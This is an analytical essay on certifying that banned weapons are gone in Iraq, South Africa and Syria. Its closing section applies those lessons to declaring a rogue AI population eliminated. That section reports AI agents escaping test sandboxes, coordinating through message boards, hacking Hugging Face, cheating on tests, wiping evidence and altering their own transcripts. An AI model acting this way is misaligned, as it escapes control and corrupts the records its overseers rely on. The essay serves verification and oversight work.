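Anyone who certifies an absence therefore has to say how much could remain without making the certificate false. Duelfer did so when he told senators that he did not expect to find "militarily significant" stocks. A more exact statement would also specify the materials, their condition, the territory and the date. For example, inspectors might certify that Iraq had no production plant and no more than a few thousand scattered, deteriorating munitions. That certificate would still be true if troops found another fifty shells, but not if they found a working factory.

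The right threshold depends on what the remaining weapons could do. Five hundred decaying shells are of little use to an army, but one can injure a bomb disposal team or help a terrorist. A single vial of a biological agent can matter more if somebody can grow its contents. Governments should also agree on the threshold before a search begins. Otherwise, each can interpret the results to support what it said beforehand, whether by treating one shell as proof of an arsenal or by dismissing a thousand as too old to count.

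Even a complete search would not have resolved the discrepancies in the old records. The British assessment of 2006 judged that the tens of thousands of chemical rockets Iraq had declared could probably never be reconciled with the findings of UNSCOM and the Iraq Survey Group. By then, hardly anyone treated the discrepancy as evidence of an arsenal.

### Why people believed this search

The Iraq Survey Group had much better access than UNMOVIC, which had managed few private interviews and had to leave after less than four months. The Group could enter any building, read captured government files and hold witnesses in custody. It could also keep working after it found nothing at the sites on its first list.

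Rihab Taha and her colleagues revealed where they had dumped anthrax only after Saddam's government had gone and Iraqis no longer had to fear him. But after American officials publicly suggested that weapons scientists might face trial, some scientists avoided the investigators. Others worried that insurgents would kill them for cooperating. The group may have missed some information as a result, but Iraqis had less reason to protect a secret arsenal than they had under Saddam. They could also make money by revealing one. Duelfer wrote that reports of hidden weapons almost never proved true and were frequently scams aimed at a reward.

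The finding was also unwelcome to the governments that had paid for it. If American investigators had announced a large stockpile, many people would have suspected them of planting it, which is why British officials had wanted UN witnesses. The investigators had no comparable motive to hide any weapons they found. Kay still thought the war had been right, according to Time's *U.S. weapons inspector David Kay testifies before the Senate*, so he was hard to dismiss as an opponent of it.

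The American and British governments welcomed the finding about Saddam's intentions, so their acceptance is weak evidence for it, and weaker than for the finding that Iraq had no stockpiles. John Scarlett, who chaired Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, sent Duelfer "nuggets" from Kay's interim report that he thought worth highlighting, including material on intent. Duelfer refused any joint drafting, but many of Scarlett's suggestions appeared in Duelfer's testimony to Congress in March 2004. Before the final report came out, British officials wanted the failure to find stockpiles presented as "yesterday's story". None of this shows that Duelfer was wrong about what Saddam wanted.

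Duelfer insisted on publishing the report unclassified so that readers, including Iraqis, could check his reasoning. He believed people would otherwise doubt it forever. Even so, the British government rejected his view that Iraq had not sought uranium abroad, saying it had intelligence it could not share with him.

Part of the American public remained unconvinced. In a July 2006 Harris poll, half of respondents said Iraq had weapons of mass destruction when the war began, up from 36 per cent in early 2005. In a Fairleigh Dickinson University survey published in January 2015, 42 per cent said it was definitely or probably true that American forces had found an active weapons programme. News of the old shells may have contributed to both results. The Harris question was also ambiguous, since someone who knew about the shells could reasonably have answered yes.

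### UNMOVIC closes without a verdict

The Security Council lifted most sanctions on Iraq in Resolution 1483 in May 2003, before the Iraq Survey Group had begun its work. It did so without first deciding that Iraq had completed the disarmament steps in Resolution 687. The new resolution still required Iraq to meet its disarmament obligations, and the Council promised to revisit the inspectors' mandates.

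UNMOVIC lasted another four years but never returned to Iraq. Its staff studied the Iraq Survey Group's findings and tried to trace equipment that had disappeared from monitored sites. In the spring of 2005, it was still submitting quarterly reports and following up its enquiries to Iraq's neighbours about equipment that might have crossed their borders (UNMOVIC, 2005).

On 29 June 2007 the Council adopted Resolution 1762, which ended the mandates of UNMOVIC and the IAEA's weapons inspectors in Iraq. Fourteen members voted in favour. Russia abstained, and its ambassador complained that the Council still had no clear answer about Iraq's weapons. The American and British foreign ministers had assured the Council in a letter that all appropriate steps had been taken to deal with Iraq's "known" weapons and programmes. The Council noted the letter but did not certify that Iraq's declarations had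 been complete or that every banned weapon was gone.

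## South Africa and Syria as comparisons

South Africa built six nuclear bombs, then dismantled them and destroyed many of the papers before telling anyone, much as Iraq did with most of its weapons in 1991. Inspectors accepted South Africa's account within six months of the disclosure. This case helps explain why Iraq's account met so much distrust. Syria gave up a large chemical arsenal under international supervision in 2014 and claimed to have declared everything, but its forces used the nerve agent sarin again in 2017, which shows that similar distrust can be justified.

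### South Africa's undeclared past

South Africa began secret research on nuclear explosives in 1971, at first for use in mining, and turned it into a weapons programme in 1974. By November 1989, when the government decided to stop, it had six bombs and parts of a seventh. President F. W. de Klerk ordered their destruction in February 1990. By September 1991 workers had melted down all the highly enriched uranium and returned it to the Atomic Energy Corporation, the state body that had produced it. South Africa then signed an agreement that opened all its nuclear material to IAEA inspection.

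South Africa declared its uranium but did not disclose that it had built bombs. The Non-Proliferation Treaty did not oblige a new member to reveal past weapons work. Waldo Stumpf, who ran the Atomic Energy Corporation, said the government had feared confrontational inspections like those in Iraq. Inspectors soon suspected a weapons programme because the corporation held a large stock of weapons-grade uranium metal. De Klerk confirmed the programme in parliament on 24 March 1993, a day after officials had finished destroying most of the classified documents.

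The IAEA inspectors' first review, *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992), shows how much a cooperative government could still keep from them. They asked to see a military site at Vastrap, in the Kalahari desert, where they found a corrugated metal building and no evidence of nuclear tests. South Africa had never tested a bomb there, but it had dug two test shafts in the 1970s, which the inspectors did not mention. They also found "no evidence" that South Africa's list of nuclear facilities was incomplete. The list left out the factory where the state arms company, Armscor, had made and stored bombs, about 15 kilometres from the main nuclear centre at Pelindaba. The factory had been cleaned out before the inspection agreement took effect, so South Africa may not have had to declare it.

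### Reconstructing the uranium output

The inspectors' main question was whether South Africa had kept back enough enriched uranium for a bomb. All of its weapons-grade uranium had come from one pilot plant at Pelindaba, which made it between January 1978 and November 1989. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the form that a bomb needs. An enrichment plant concentrates it in a small amount of product and leaves a large amount of depleted uranium. Inspectors could therefore check the declared output with a balance:

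uranium-235 fed in = uranium-235 in the product + uranium-235 in the depleted uranium + losses

The calculation is very sensitive to the measured share of uranium-235 left in the depleted uranium. A hypothetical plant processes 100 tonnes of natural uranium containing 700 kilograms of uranium-235, and nearly all of the 100 tonnes comes out depleted. If the depleted uranium is still 0.5 per cent uranium-235, the product contains about 200 kilograms of it. If the figure is 0.45 per cent, the product contains about 250 kilograms, and the extra 50 kilograms is roughly enough for one simple bomb.

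South Africa's balance did not add up at first. Its plant managers had measured the enriched uranium carefully, but they had no formal system for checking their measurements of the depleted uranium, which they considered almost worthless. Iraq often gave innocent explanations of this kind, but in South Africa the inspectors could test the explanation. They could still sample the depleted uranium, and they had operating records for the plant's whole life, including what went in, what came out and which parts of the plant were working on a given day.

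South Africa at first offered only some of these records. After the team replied that they were not enough, it received accounting records, import records and data on electricity use. Enrichment uses a lot of power, so an unrecorded production run should have shown up in the electricity figures. However, these went back only to 1980 and missed the first year and a half of production. The inspectors checked the records at random for consistency and looked closely at periods when output had risen or fallen. They had more records than they could have demanded, because many dated from the mid-1970s and inspection agreements required countries to keep such records for only five years.

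By September 1993 the team had gone through many thousands of records and questioned the corporation's staff about particular shutdowns and chemical losses. The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) reported that this had substantially reduced the discrepancy at the pilot plant. The team also estimated how much highly enriched uranium the plant could have produced, and found the result consistent with the amount South Africa had declared.

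UNSCOM had few reliable records of how Iraq's fermenters were used, so its upper limits for Iraq's anthrax were about two to five times the declared amount. In South Africa, the operating records lowered the upper limit to about the declared figure, so little could have been hidden.

### The bombs and their missing papers

After de Klerk's announcement, nuclear weapons experts joined the team. Kelley notes that South Africa invited the IAEA to visit every site associated with the old programme. The inspectors also chose some sites themselves. They audited each transfer of weapons-grade uranium between the Atomic Energy Corporation and Armscor, and concluded that all of it had come back. For the other bomb parts, they compared the identification numbers on surviving components with logbooks of each weapon's construction. In July 1993 they watched South Africa fill the Kalahari test shafts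 with sand and reinforced concrete.

Several gaps remained. South Africa had no records of how much natural and depleted uranium had gone into experimental devices. Nobody had documented the dismantling of the first bomb's non-nuclear parts, and for the later ones there were only short handwritten lists. A second enrichment plant, which made low-enriched fuel for power stations, also had an unexplained discrepancy, which the team had set aside as less urgent. South Africa refused to identify some of its foreign uranium suppliers and withheld the shipping documents.

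UNMOVIC faced most of the same problems in Iraq. They mattered less in South Africa because the gaps mostly concerned items that could not cause a nuclear explosion by themselves. Inspectors could tolerate a missing list of casings or electronics if they knew where the enriched uranium was. In Iraq's chemical and biological files, the gaps concerned the agents and the filled weapons.

South Africa also destroyed designs that could have helped someone build a bomb but kept the records that showed what had happened to the uranium, roughly the reverse of what Iraq had done in 1991. The IAEA approved of South Africa's approach and recommended destroying some of the remaining drawings and photographs, as well as the archive records after allowing three months for further questions.

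De Klerk also did not have to change the uranium figures, because South Africa had included the uranium from the bombs in its 1991 declaration. He only had to explain what the uranium had been for. South Africa's earlier lie therefore did less damage than Iraq's. When Iraq admitted that it had made biological weapons, or more VX than it had declared, it had to change its totals, and inspectors had to ask what else was wrong with them.

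Hans Blix headed the IAEA during the South African inspections, while its teams were also dismantling Iraq's nuclear programme, so lenient inspectors alone do not explain South Africa's success. The officials von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos later described the South African work, and by then Dillon was deputy head of the agency's Iraq team. The IAEA also worded its findings cautiously, calling it "reasonable to conclude" that the uranium accounts were consistent. It did not publish the size of the remaining discrepancy, so outsiders could not judge whether it was smaller than a bomb's worth. The IAEA General Conference took note of the findings and asked South Africa to remain transparent.

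The South African case shows little about how Iraq could have accounted for its anthrax. Inspectors accepted that South Africa had ended its nuclear weapons programme, but no international body verified the end of its chemical and biological programmes. Nuclear weapons are the easiest kind to trace, and they were also the one area where Iraq came close to satisfying inspectors.

### Syria's declaration of 2013

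On 21 August 2013 rockets filled with sarin killed an estimated 1,400 people in Ghouta, an area outside Damascus. The following month, under threat of American attack, Bashar al-Assad's government joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans these weapons. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty. Ships took the chemicals out of Syria in 2014 for destruction abroad. The OPCW eventually verified that all of these chemicals and all 27 declared production facilities were gone.

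The announcements that the job was complete were true of the declared arsenal, but they did not establish that Syria had declared everything. OPCW staff began finding gaps and inconsistencies in 2014. They eventually identified 26 issues and resolved only seven. According to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), the other 19 involved "large quantities of potentially undeclared and/or unverified" chemical agents and munitions.

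Up to this point Syria's case looked much like Iraq's. But in March and April 2017, sarin killed or sickened people in the towns of Ltamenah and Khan Shaykhun, and international investigators attributed the attacks to Assad's forces. They also held the government responsible for a chlorine attack on Douma in April 2018. Syria and its ally Russia rejected these findings.

The sarin attacks were much stronger evidence than a gap in the accounts, because a government with no sarin cannot use it. If the investigators were right to attribute the attacks to the Syrian government, it had either hidden some sarin in 2013 or made more since. The Douma attack was weaker evidence of a hidden stockpile, because chlorine is a common industrial chemical that Syria could legally own for civilian purposes.

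In July 2020 the OPCW's Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and the facilities connected with the Ltamenah attacks, and to resolve the open issues. Syria did none of this, and in April 2021 the treaty's members suspended several of its rights in the organisation.

### Discoveries after Assad's fall

Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new government under Ahmad al-Sharaa promised to cooperate. Syria had declared 26 chemical weapons sites, but the OPCW had information on more than 100 others possibly involved in the programme. It began sending teams in March 2025. That August they sampled decaying buried barrels, and laboratories found a chemical warfare agent. More samples in January 2026 contained a second agent.

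In May 2026 a team visiting undeclared sites in central Syria and near the northern coast reported finding dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, along with chemicals and thousands of pages of documents. Mohamad Katoub, Syria's representative to the OPCW, said there were more than 70 bombs and rockets and that searchers had also found ingredients for sarin, according to Hit 96.7, a radio station in the United Arab Emirates. Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria* reported that some of the rockets were of the type used in Ghouta and some of the bombs matched those used at Ltamenah and Khan Shaykhun.

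In June Syria amended its declaration to add a production facility, two storage sites, empty munitions and a chemical used in making nerve agents. In August the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first chemical munitions it had seen destroyed in Syria since 2014. *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (Ibrahim, 2026) reports that inspectors identified more suspected equipment in early November.

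The 42 bombs were empty, like the rocket warheads found in Iraq in early 2003, which Blix was later inclined to regard as debris. The Syrian find supports a stronger conclusion because it included sarin ingredients and bombs that matched those used in attacks after the supposed disarmament. It proves that Assad's declaration was false, but not that he kept anything close to the amounts the 19 open issues might involve.

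Russia disputed even this, telling the Security Council in June that the OPCW had "long ago compromised itself", according to UN News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). In September, according to the United Nations' meeting transcript *The situation in the Middle East* (2026), Russia said that armed groups had held much of Syria during the civil war and that extremists had used chemical weapons too. Inspectors should consider that possibility for each site and barrel, but it is a poor explanation for the aerial bombs, which insurgents without an air force could hardly have used. Russia also said that the OPCW had dragged out its questions for over ten years to pressure Damascus. Iraq had made almost the same complaint about UNSCOM when it had very few weapons left, whereas Assad's government still had weapons and used them.

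The new government's accounting also has gaps. In January 2026 inspectors went to see 75 undeclared cylinders near Aleppo and learned that they had disappeared. The Syrian army opened an investigation. Israel's bombing of chemical weapons sites after Assad fell may have destroyed evidence as well as weapons. Flatoff (2026), in *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*, quotes Katoub as saying he does not "believe that we'll be able to have a 100-percent accurate declaration".

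Even with a helpful government in Syria, inspectors had been visiting sites for 14 months before they reported the bombs and rockets. That delay is a reason for caution in relying on the Iraq Survey Group's failure to find a stockpile. But the group had far more people than the OPCW and visited about 1,200 sites, while the OPCW had reached just over 20 by May 2026.

### Five points of comparison

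| | Iraq, 1991–2003 | South Africa, 1991–1993 | Syria, 2013–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records kept | Few for the secret destruction; others burned or withheld | Production and transfer records kept; designs mostly destroyed | Assad's government left gaps; its successor handed over more than 60,000 pages |
| Witnesses free to speak | Rarely, before the invasion | Staff briefed inspectors with government support | Not under Assad; former experts have since given interviews |
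| Motive to disclose | Weak, because relief from sanctions seemed unlikely | Strong once the bombs were gone | Very weak under Assad; strong for his successors |
| Size of the hidden item | From a vial of bacteria to a missile | Enough enriched uranium for a bomb, from one known plant | Bombs, rockets and chemicals, at any of more than 100 sites |
| Judges' stake in the answer | Washington wanted Saddam removed; Russia and France wanted sanctions eased | No major power was seeking a reason for war | Western governments opposed Assad; Russia protected him |

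South Africa had the advantage on all five rows, so it cannot show which one mattered most. Iraq's nuclear file helps answer that question, because the IAEA nearly closed it despite dealing with the same dishonest government. Good records and a traceable material could therefore make up for a bad reputation with inspectors, though they did not persuade Dick Cheney, whose government was preparing to remove Saddam.

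Missing records and frightened witnesses can explain why inspectors could not resolve a case, but they cannot show whether weapons exist. Iraq in 1998 and Syria in 2016 both had large gaps in their accounts and officials who could not speak freely. Investigators found sarin in Syrian towns in 2017, whereas the best evidence of hidden chemical and biological weapons in Iraq concerned events in 1991 or earlier. The most striking later claims about Iraq came from Curveball, whose story was false. A government deciding whether to believe a declaration should therefore give most weight to evidence from after the date the weapons were supposedly gone.

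Syria's change of government reversed the state's motives. Under Assad, the discovery of an undeclared bomb would have exposed a treaty violation and could have linked his forces to an attack. Sharaa's government gets credit for finding such a bomb and can blame Assad for it. That gives it some reason to overstate what he left behind, so the OPCW's own samples and inspections still matter. Individual witnesses may have less to gain from disclosure than their government does. Syria has arrested 18 people suspected of involvement in the programme, and others who worked on it may keep quiet, as some Iraqi scientists did when American officials talked of trials.

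The size of a hidden item affects how hard it is to find and how much a small remnant matters. South Africa could have hidden enough uranium for a bomb in a small room, but the uranium would have come from a plant whose output inspectors could reconstruct. Syria's bombs were bulky, but searchers still needed to know which of many sites to visit. Iraq's biological weapons were the worst case, because someone could have kept a vial of bacteria without creating a discrepancy in any records.

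The interests of the governments judging the evidence are harder to assess. The United States and its allies wanted Saddam gone and were wrong about his weapons, but they also opposed Assad and were right about his. Russia had reasons to play down the evidence in Syria. A government's stake in an answer is a good reason to check its evidence, but it doesn't show that the answer is wrong.

Governments also responded differently to doubts about Syria's declaration. They left the matter unresolved and suspended some of Syria's rights, which they could restore later. The United States carried out air strikes in 2017 and 2018 in response to chemical attacks, not because of discrepancies in the declaration. Wrongly suspecting Syria would have done much less harm than invading Iraq by mistake.

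In July 2026 the OPCW's Executive Council restored Syria's rights while all 19 issues were still open. The same issues had counted against Assad, but members no longer saw them as signs that the government in Damascus was hiding something. That is a sensible reason to treat the new government better. It does not show how many of Assad's weapons remain in Syria, and the OPCW is still searching for them.

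## What the Iraq case implies for declaring a rogue AI population gone

A government or company may one day have to claim that it has eliminated every copy of an AI system that was running and spreading outside anyone's control. No self-sustaining population of this kind was publicly known as of December 2026. Nobody has tried to certify the end of one, so any lesson from Iraq has to be inferred from a different problem. But AI companies have already had to hunt for agents that broke out of tests and report that they had stopped them.

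### What AI systems could do by late 2026

An AI agent is a system that uses software tools to carry out tasks with little supervision. To spread, it would have to copy its weights (the files of numbers that make up a trained model) and run them on another computer. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) counts this as self-replication only if the agent sets up a complete working replica without human supervision.

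In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that models could not reliably complete some of the necessary steps, such as passing identity checks to rent cloud computers. It said that only certain laboratory tests had shown systems able to keep running despite attempts to shut them down. Three months later, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* reported that, in tests, models had broken into computers and copied themselves, and warned that people might release such agents deliberately.

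A lasting population would also need money and computers. In June, *OpenLife* (2026) described a monitored experiment in which agents had to earn their continued operation. They still depended on budgets, online platforms and human help, and websites' tests for human users hindered them. The experiment was so contained that these limits offer little reassurance about other agents.

In the most serious known incident, in July, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents had communicated through an improvised message board, and about 700 of them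 joined the attack. The attack grew out of the agents' attempts to cheat on the test.

Other developers found similar cases. Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which its model Claude compromised a real organisation's systems, according to McKerchar, writing for the security company Sophos. Fortune (2026) reported that the UK's AI Security Institute found that agents it was testing had attacked service providers and then wiped the evidence. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the risk from agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It documented dozens more incidents, according to The Decoder, a technology news site.

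Sourbut wrote in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (October 2026) that AI systems had already broken into other people's computers and out of their own test environments, but that full escape was still hypothetical. That judgment is based on what people have noticed. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that copies an organisation believes it has shut down could persist as a "shadow population" that nobody oversees.

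### An incomplete count inside one company

OpenAI had to find and stop its agents twice in July 2026. Early that month, heavy agent activity crashed an internal software service that the agents had been using as a message board. OpenAI rebuilt the service, which erased the messages but didn't change the behaviour that produced them, and resumed its tests. By 8 July agents had created a new message board, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

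OpenAI discovered the larger problem on 19 July. In its technical report, OpenAI says it removed the "known footholds" the agents had left. By 23 July staff had reported shutting down all work involving the family of research models behind most of the attack. On 29 July OpenAI shut down one more checkpoint, a little-used saved version of a model from the same family.

Like some Iraqi declarations, the report of 23 July was incomplete, even if everything in it was correct. OpenAI found and disclosed the extra checkpoint itself, so there is no need to suspect concealment. But it took OpenAI six more days to find a model on its own systems, during a company-wide investigation. A count of copies on strangers' computers would deserve much less confidence, and the least active copies would probably be the easiest to miss.

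On 19 July, agents using a different OpenAI model found keys and code that earlier agents had left behind, and used them to regain administrator access. Even if responders delete every copy of one model, a different model may be able to use what it left.

METR and OpenAI had agreed on seven questions about the agents' behaviour. These did not cover how far the agents had compromised the systems or how well OpenAI was repairing the damage, and METR did not check whether the clean-up was complete. Readers could rely on METR for a detailed account of what many of the agents did, but not for assurance that OpenAI had removed everything.

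### Why counting deletions gives no total

Bacteria cannot multiply without nutrients, so UNSCOM could use the amount of missing growth medium to estimate the most anthrax Iraq might have made. Copying a model, by contrast, uses up almost nothing. If responders delete 1,000 copies, they learn only that there were at least 1,000, and any surviving copy could make more while they are counting. The IAEA could check South Africa's uranium because all the weapons-grade material came from one plant. The first copy of a model comes from its developer, but later copies can be made from any other copy.

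Computing power is a closer equivalent to growth medium, because a large model needs powerful chips to run at a useful speed. A rough ceiling would be

most copies running at once = chips nobody can account for ÷ chips needed per copy

Suppose investigators cannot account for 8,000 suitable chips, and each copy needs eight. At most 1,000 copies could be running on the missing chips. Like the anthrax estimates, this is a maximum, and there might be no copies at all. The maximum would double if engineers found a way to run the model on four chips. If each copy does need eight, investigators would have to account for all but seven of the missing chips to rule out even one copy.

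The formula doesn't cover copies in storage, which need only disk space. Investigators might be able to show that no large population was running by looking for the computing power it would need, much as the IAEA could look for uranium enrichment plants. They might still be unable to show that nobody had kept a file of the weights, which, like a vial of bacteria, would be easier to hide.

Stored weights also do not decay. UNMOVIC could largely dismiss old nerve agent rockets because their contents had spoiled, but an intact file would work as well after ten years as on the first day. It could still become less dangerous if software companies fixed the weaknesses the model had exploited, or if newer models overtook it. OpenAI expects many outside models, including open-source ones, to match the capabilities of its July agents soon, after which one more old copy would add little to the danger.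 On the other hand, cheaper computing would let more people run it. Investigators would have to compare an old copy with current defences rather than rely on its age.

### How much one surviving copy matters

The Iraq Survey Group could say that Iraq had no significant stockpile even though hundreds of old shells remained. That standard may be too weak for a rogue AI population, because a remnant of one, unlike leftover shells, might reproduce.

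Suppose a population of 1,000 copies can double every week, and responders destroy all but one. The survivor could produce 1,024 copies in ten weeks. If responders missed ten copies, the population would pass its old size in seven weeks. Destroying 99.9 per cent of the copies instead of 99 per cent would therefore delay the population's recovery by only about three weeks.

A real population might grow much more slowly or not at all, since each new copy needs a computer and somebody has to pay for it. The agents in *OpenLife* relied on outside support throughout. A copy that has lost its accounts and money may be unable to spread, and a file on a disconnected drive cannot start itself. The tolerable size of a remnant would depend on how hard computing power had become to obtain and how quickly defenders would notice new growth.

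A small remnant could be more dangerous if someone wanted to restart the population, because that person would need only one working copy. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* treats deliberate release by humans as a separate threat from agents acting on their own. Investigators should therefore ask who might hold the weights and why, as well as how many copies are running.

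### Who could make the declaration

The Security Council put the burden of proof on Iraq because Iraq had made the weapons and controlled most of the information about them. A rogue population might have no comparable owner. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, no party could enforce a shutdown everywhere once such a population was loose, although its actions would still be attributable to the organisation that first deployed it. Investigators might not know which organisation that was. In exercises described in RAND's *Infinite Potential* (October 2025), participants advising the US president on a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents found that they needed to establish who was responsible before they could shape an international response.

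A developer could at least account for its own copies by listing where it had stored the weights, who had access to them, when anyone transferred them and which computers had run them. Reliable records showing that the weights had never left its systems would be strong evidence that nobody outside had a copy. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, urge governments to strengthen protection of model weights. Better protection would also make such records easier to believe.

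Once the weights had left the developer's computers, the developer might know no more than anyone else about where they had gone. If a rule required it to prove that no outside copies remained, it could lack the evidence to do so, as even an honest Iraq could have. Cloud companies, internet providers and governments would each have to account for the computers they controlled, and somebody would have to decide what to do about computers that none of them controlled.

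A captured agent's statement that no other copies existed would prove as little as Iraq's denials did, and the agent might not know whether there were any.

Developers would also need a reason to correct their mistakes. Iraq's late admissions usually brought more suspicion and no relief, which discouraged further disclosure. If regulators punished a company for reporting an overlooked checkpoint as severely as for hiding one, the next company might keep quiet. METR acknowledged a related problem in its own investigation. Its report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and this concern affected some of its drafting and redaction choices, though it stood by its conclusions.

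The burden of proof also matters less if the penalty for failing to meet it can be reversed. OpenAI now expects staff who receive a severe alert about a model to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. A mistaken pause wastes some research time, but shutting down other people's networks because a developer could not prove that no copies remained would do far more harm. The people affected could reasonably demand evidence that copies were still running.

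### Searching beyond the declared computers

No organisation could search every computer in the world the way the Iraq Survey Group searched occupied Iraq. Model copies could be on machines in dozens of countries. Many of those machines would be privately owned, and most of the owners would have no connection to the rogue AI.

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, observes that nuclear inspections designed around declared facilities repeatedly missed undeclared ones, and that Iraq's secret programme led governments to strengthen the inspections. The strongest later systems have had no known major failures, which is encouraging, although an undiscovered failure would not appear in the record.

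Baker thinks that governments could reduce the problems of verifying AI agreements to a level that nuclear arms control has managed before. They would first have to develop secure ways to inspect chips and set up an initial inspection system that they could expand. His proposals concern the large numbers of specialised chips used to train models. Preparing in advance is probably the part that would help with a rogue population, because inspectors in Iraq had to negotiate access during a crisis, and investigators looking for a spreading AI system would have less time.

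*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten ways to find unauthorised data centres and training runs. Governments could use satellite images, electricity data, customs records, financial records and whistleblowers without entering a suspected site. Inspectors could visit data centres, chip factories and AI developers if the host country permitted it. Chips could also report their location or any unauthorised use. Wasil and colleagues warn that no single method is foolproof, and that rough measurements of energy use may detect only large violations.

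Running a few copies takes far less computing power than training a large new model, so these methods would be much better at finding a secret data centre than at finding a few surviving copies. They would still be worth using because, like the Iraq Survey Group's methods, several would fail for different reasons. A large AI population would probably need to use electricity and chips, pay for them and communicate over networks. If independent checks on all of these found nothing, a large population would be much less likely.

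Governments might consider more drastic measures before a careful search was complete. In a 2025 paper for RAND, an American research institute, Vermeer examined three technical strategies against a globally distributed rogue AI: a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a global internet shutdown and specialised AI tools. He limited the study to options the United States could in theory carry out alone and at short notice.

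Stopping a rogue AI population does not prove that it is gone. An internet shutdown would interrupt communication but leave stored copies in place. An electromagnetic pulse might destroy some copies together with the records needed to count them. Governments would then have created the same problem for themselves as Iraq did when it secretly destroyed weapons in 1991.

### Deletion that others can check

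Iraq would have had a much stronger case if UNSCOM had watched it destroy all its weapons. For a rogue AI population, the equivalent is for independent witnesses to watch a developer or cloud company identify copies, record each one's version, and delete them. Investigators might need to keep one copy under strict control to compare with suspicious files. OpenAI did something similar after the July incident, when it moved the affected checkpoints into restricted storage and removed the available copies from their original locations.

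People would have to agree on what counted as a copy before they started deleting. If a certificate covered only exact copies, it could be true while a slightly altered version was still running. OpenAI stopped work on models derived from the research model as well as on the model itself. The certificate should also cover any accounts, keys and programs the agents had left behind, because of what OpenAI discovered on 19 July.

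Witnesses can confirm that a copy was deleted, but not that the list of copies was complete. Separate records can help check the list, as they did when UNMOVIC compared Iraq's list of chemical weapons staff with its own files. METR did a similar check in the Hugging Face case, taking 100 random messages from the agents' message board and looking for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. It concluded that its transcripts covered the vast majority of the relevant activity. The check would still have missed an agent that left no trace in either set of records.

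The logs also have to be trustworthy. Agents had altered about 7 per cent of the transcripts METR examined. All the changes it saw were small experiments, but it could not rule out that it had missed others. It also thought it possible but unlikely that agents had materially altered the message board's records. These records are much more useful if the company begins, before any incident, to store copies where the agents cannot change them. The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and have the most serious ones investigated in depth.

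### A threshold and a chance of detection

The claim that no copies exist anywhere would be almost impossible to support, and one forgotten file would make it false. Investigators could make a narrower claim that specifies the date, the versions covered, the computers searched and how many running copies the search could have missed.

For example, suppose a search has a 20 per cent chance of finding any particular running copy, and that each copy's chance is independent of the others. The probability of missing all the copies is then 0.8 multiplied by itself once for each copy:

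| Copies running | Chance that the search misses all of them |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
| 5 | 33% |
| 10 | 11% |
| 20 | 1% |

If 20 copies were running, this search would have about a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one. Investigators who found nothing could report that figure, but they could not say much about whether a single copy remained. The calculation is too optimistic if the copies behave alike, because whatever hides one may hide them all. Repeated inspections in Iraq had the same problem.

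Governments never had a good estimate of how often inspectors in Iraq would miss hidden weapons. Computer searches may be easier to test. Organisers could place harmless marker programs on cooperating networks, without telling the searchers where, and count how many the searchers find. Tests on a past incident are less reliable. OpenAI says its present monitoring would have caught the July agents more than a day before they breached Hugging Face, but its researchers had improved that monitoring using what they learned from the incident, and the next group of agents may behave differently.

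The threshold should reflect how fast the copies could spread and how much harm they could do before anyone noticed. A threshold of 20 copies might be acceptable for a weak model that could not pay for its own computers, but far too high for one that could attack hospitals within hours. As with Iraq's old shells, governments should choose the threshold before they see the results.

### Judges and qualified findings

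They should also agree in advance who will decide whether the evidence meets the threshold. In Iraq, governments with conflicting aims made that decision. A developer may want to declare an incident closed so that it can resume work, while a rival company or hostile government may want it kept open. An agreement would make it harder to change the test once the answer was known, though it would not remove these interests.

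The judges would need evidence that the developer could not select alone. METR first received about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion, and later a broader set that brought the total to about 1,300. It expanded and revised its report considerably because of the additional transcripts. OpenAI cooperated with METR's requests, but it set the dates under investigation and could redact unpublished information. In a dispute over whether a dangerous population still existed, outsiders would probably need the right to demand records.

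METR gave a useful example of a qualified negative finding in the Hugging Face case. Some agents had tried to erase parts of their own transcripts, and METR saw no evidence that any had succeeded by 13 July, the last day it was asked to examine. It acknowledged that a successful attempt might have erased the evidence that it happened, but it was relatively confident in its finding because the agents had failed so often. It could not rule out that they succeeded later, after they had compromised more of OpenAI's systems. METR (2026) had also limited its conclusions in March, when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It named the versions of the report it had read and promised to update its review if later changes materially affected its opinions.

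The form of METR's finding about the transcripts would also suit a claim of elimination, although the finding did not concern the number of rogue copies. METR stated its conclusion, the dates it covered and the reason for it, and acknowledged what its methods might have missed. Stating the reason also helps readers see when a conclusion might stop being true. Reviewers need to revisit a judgment that depends on a model's limited abilities when the model improves, and a judgment that a remnant cannot spread when computing becomes cheaper.

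### Monitoring after the claim

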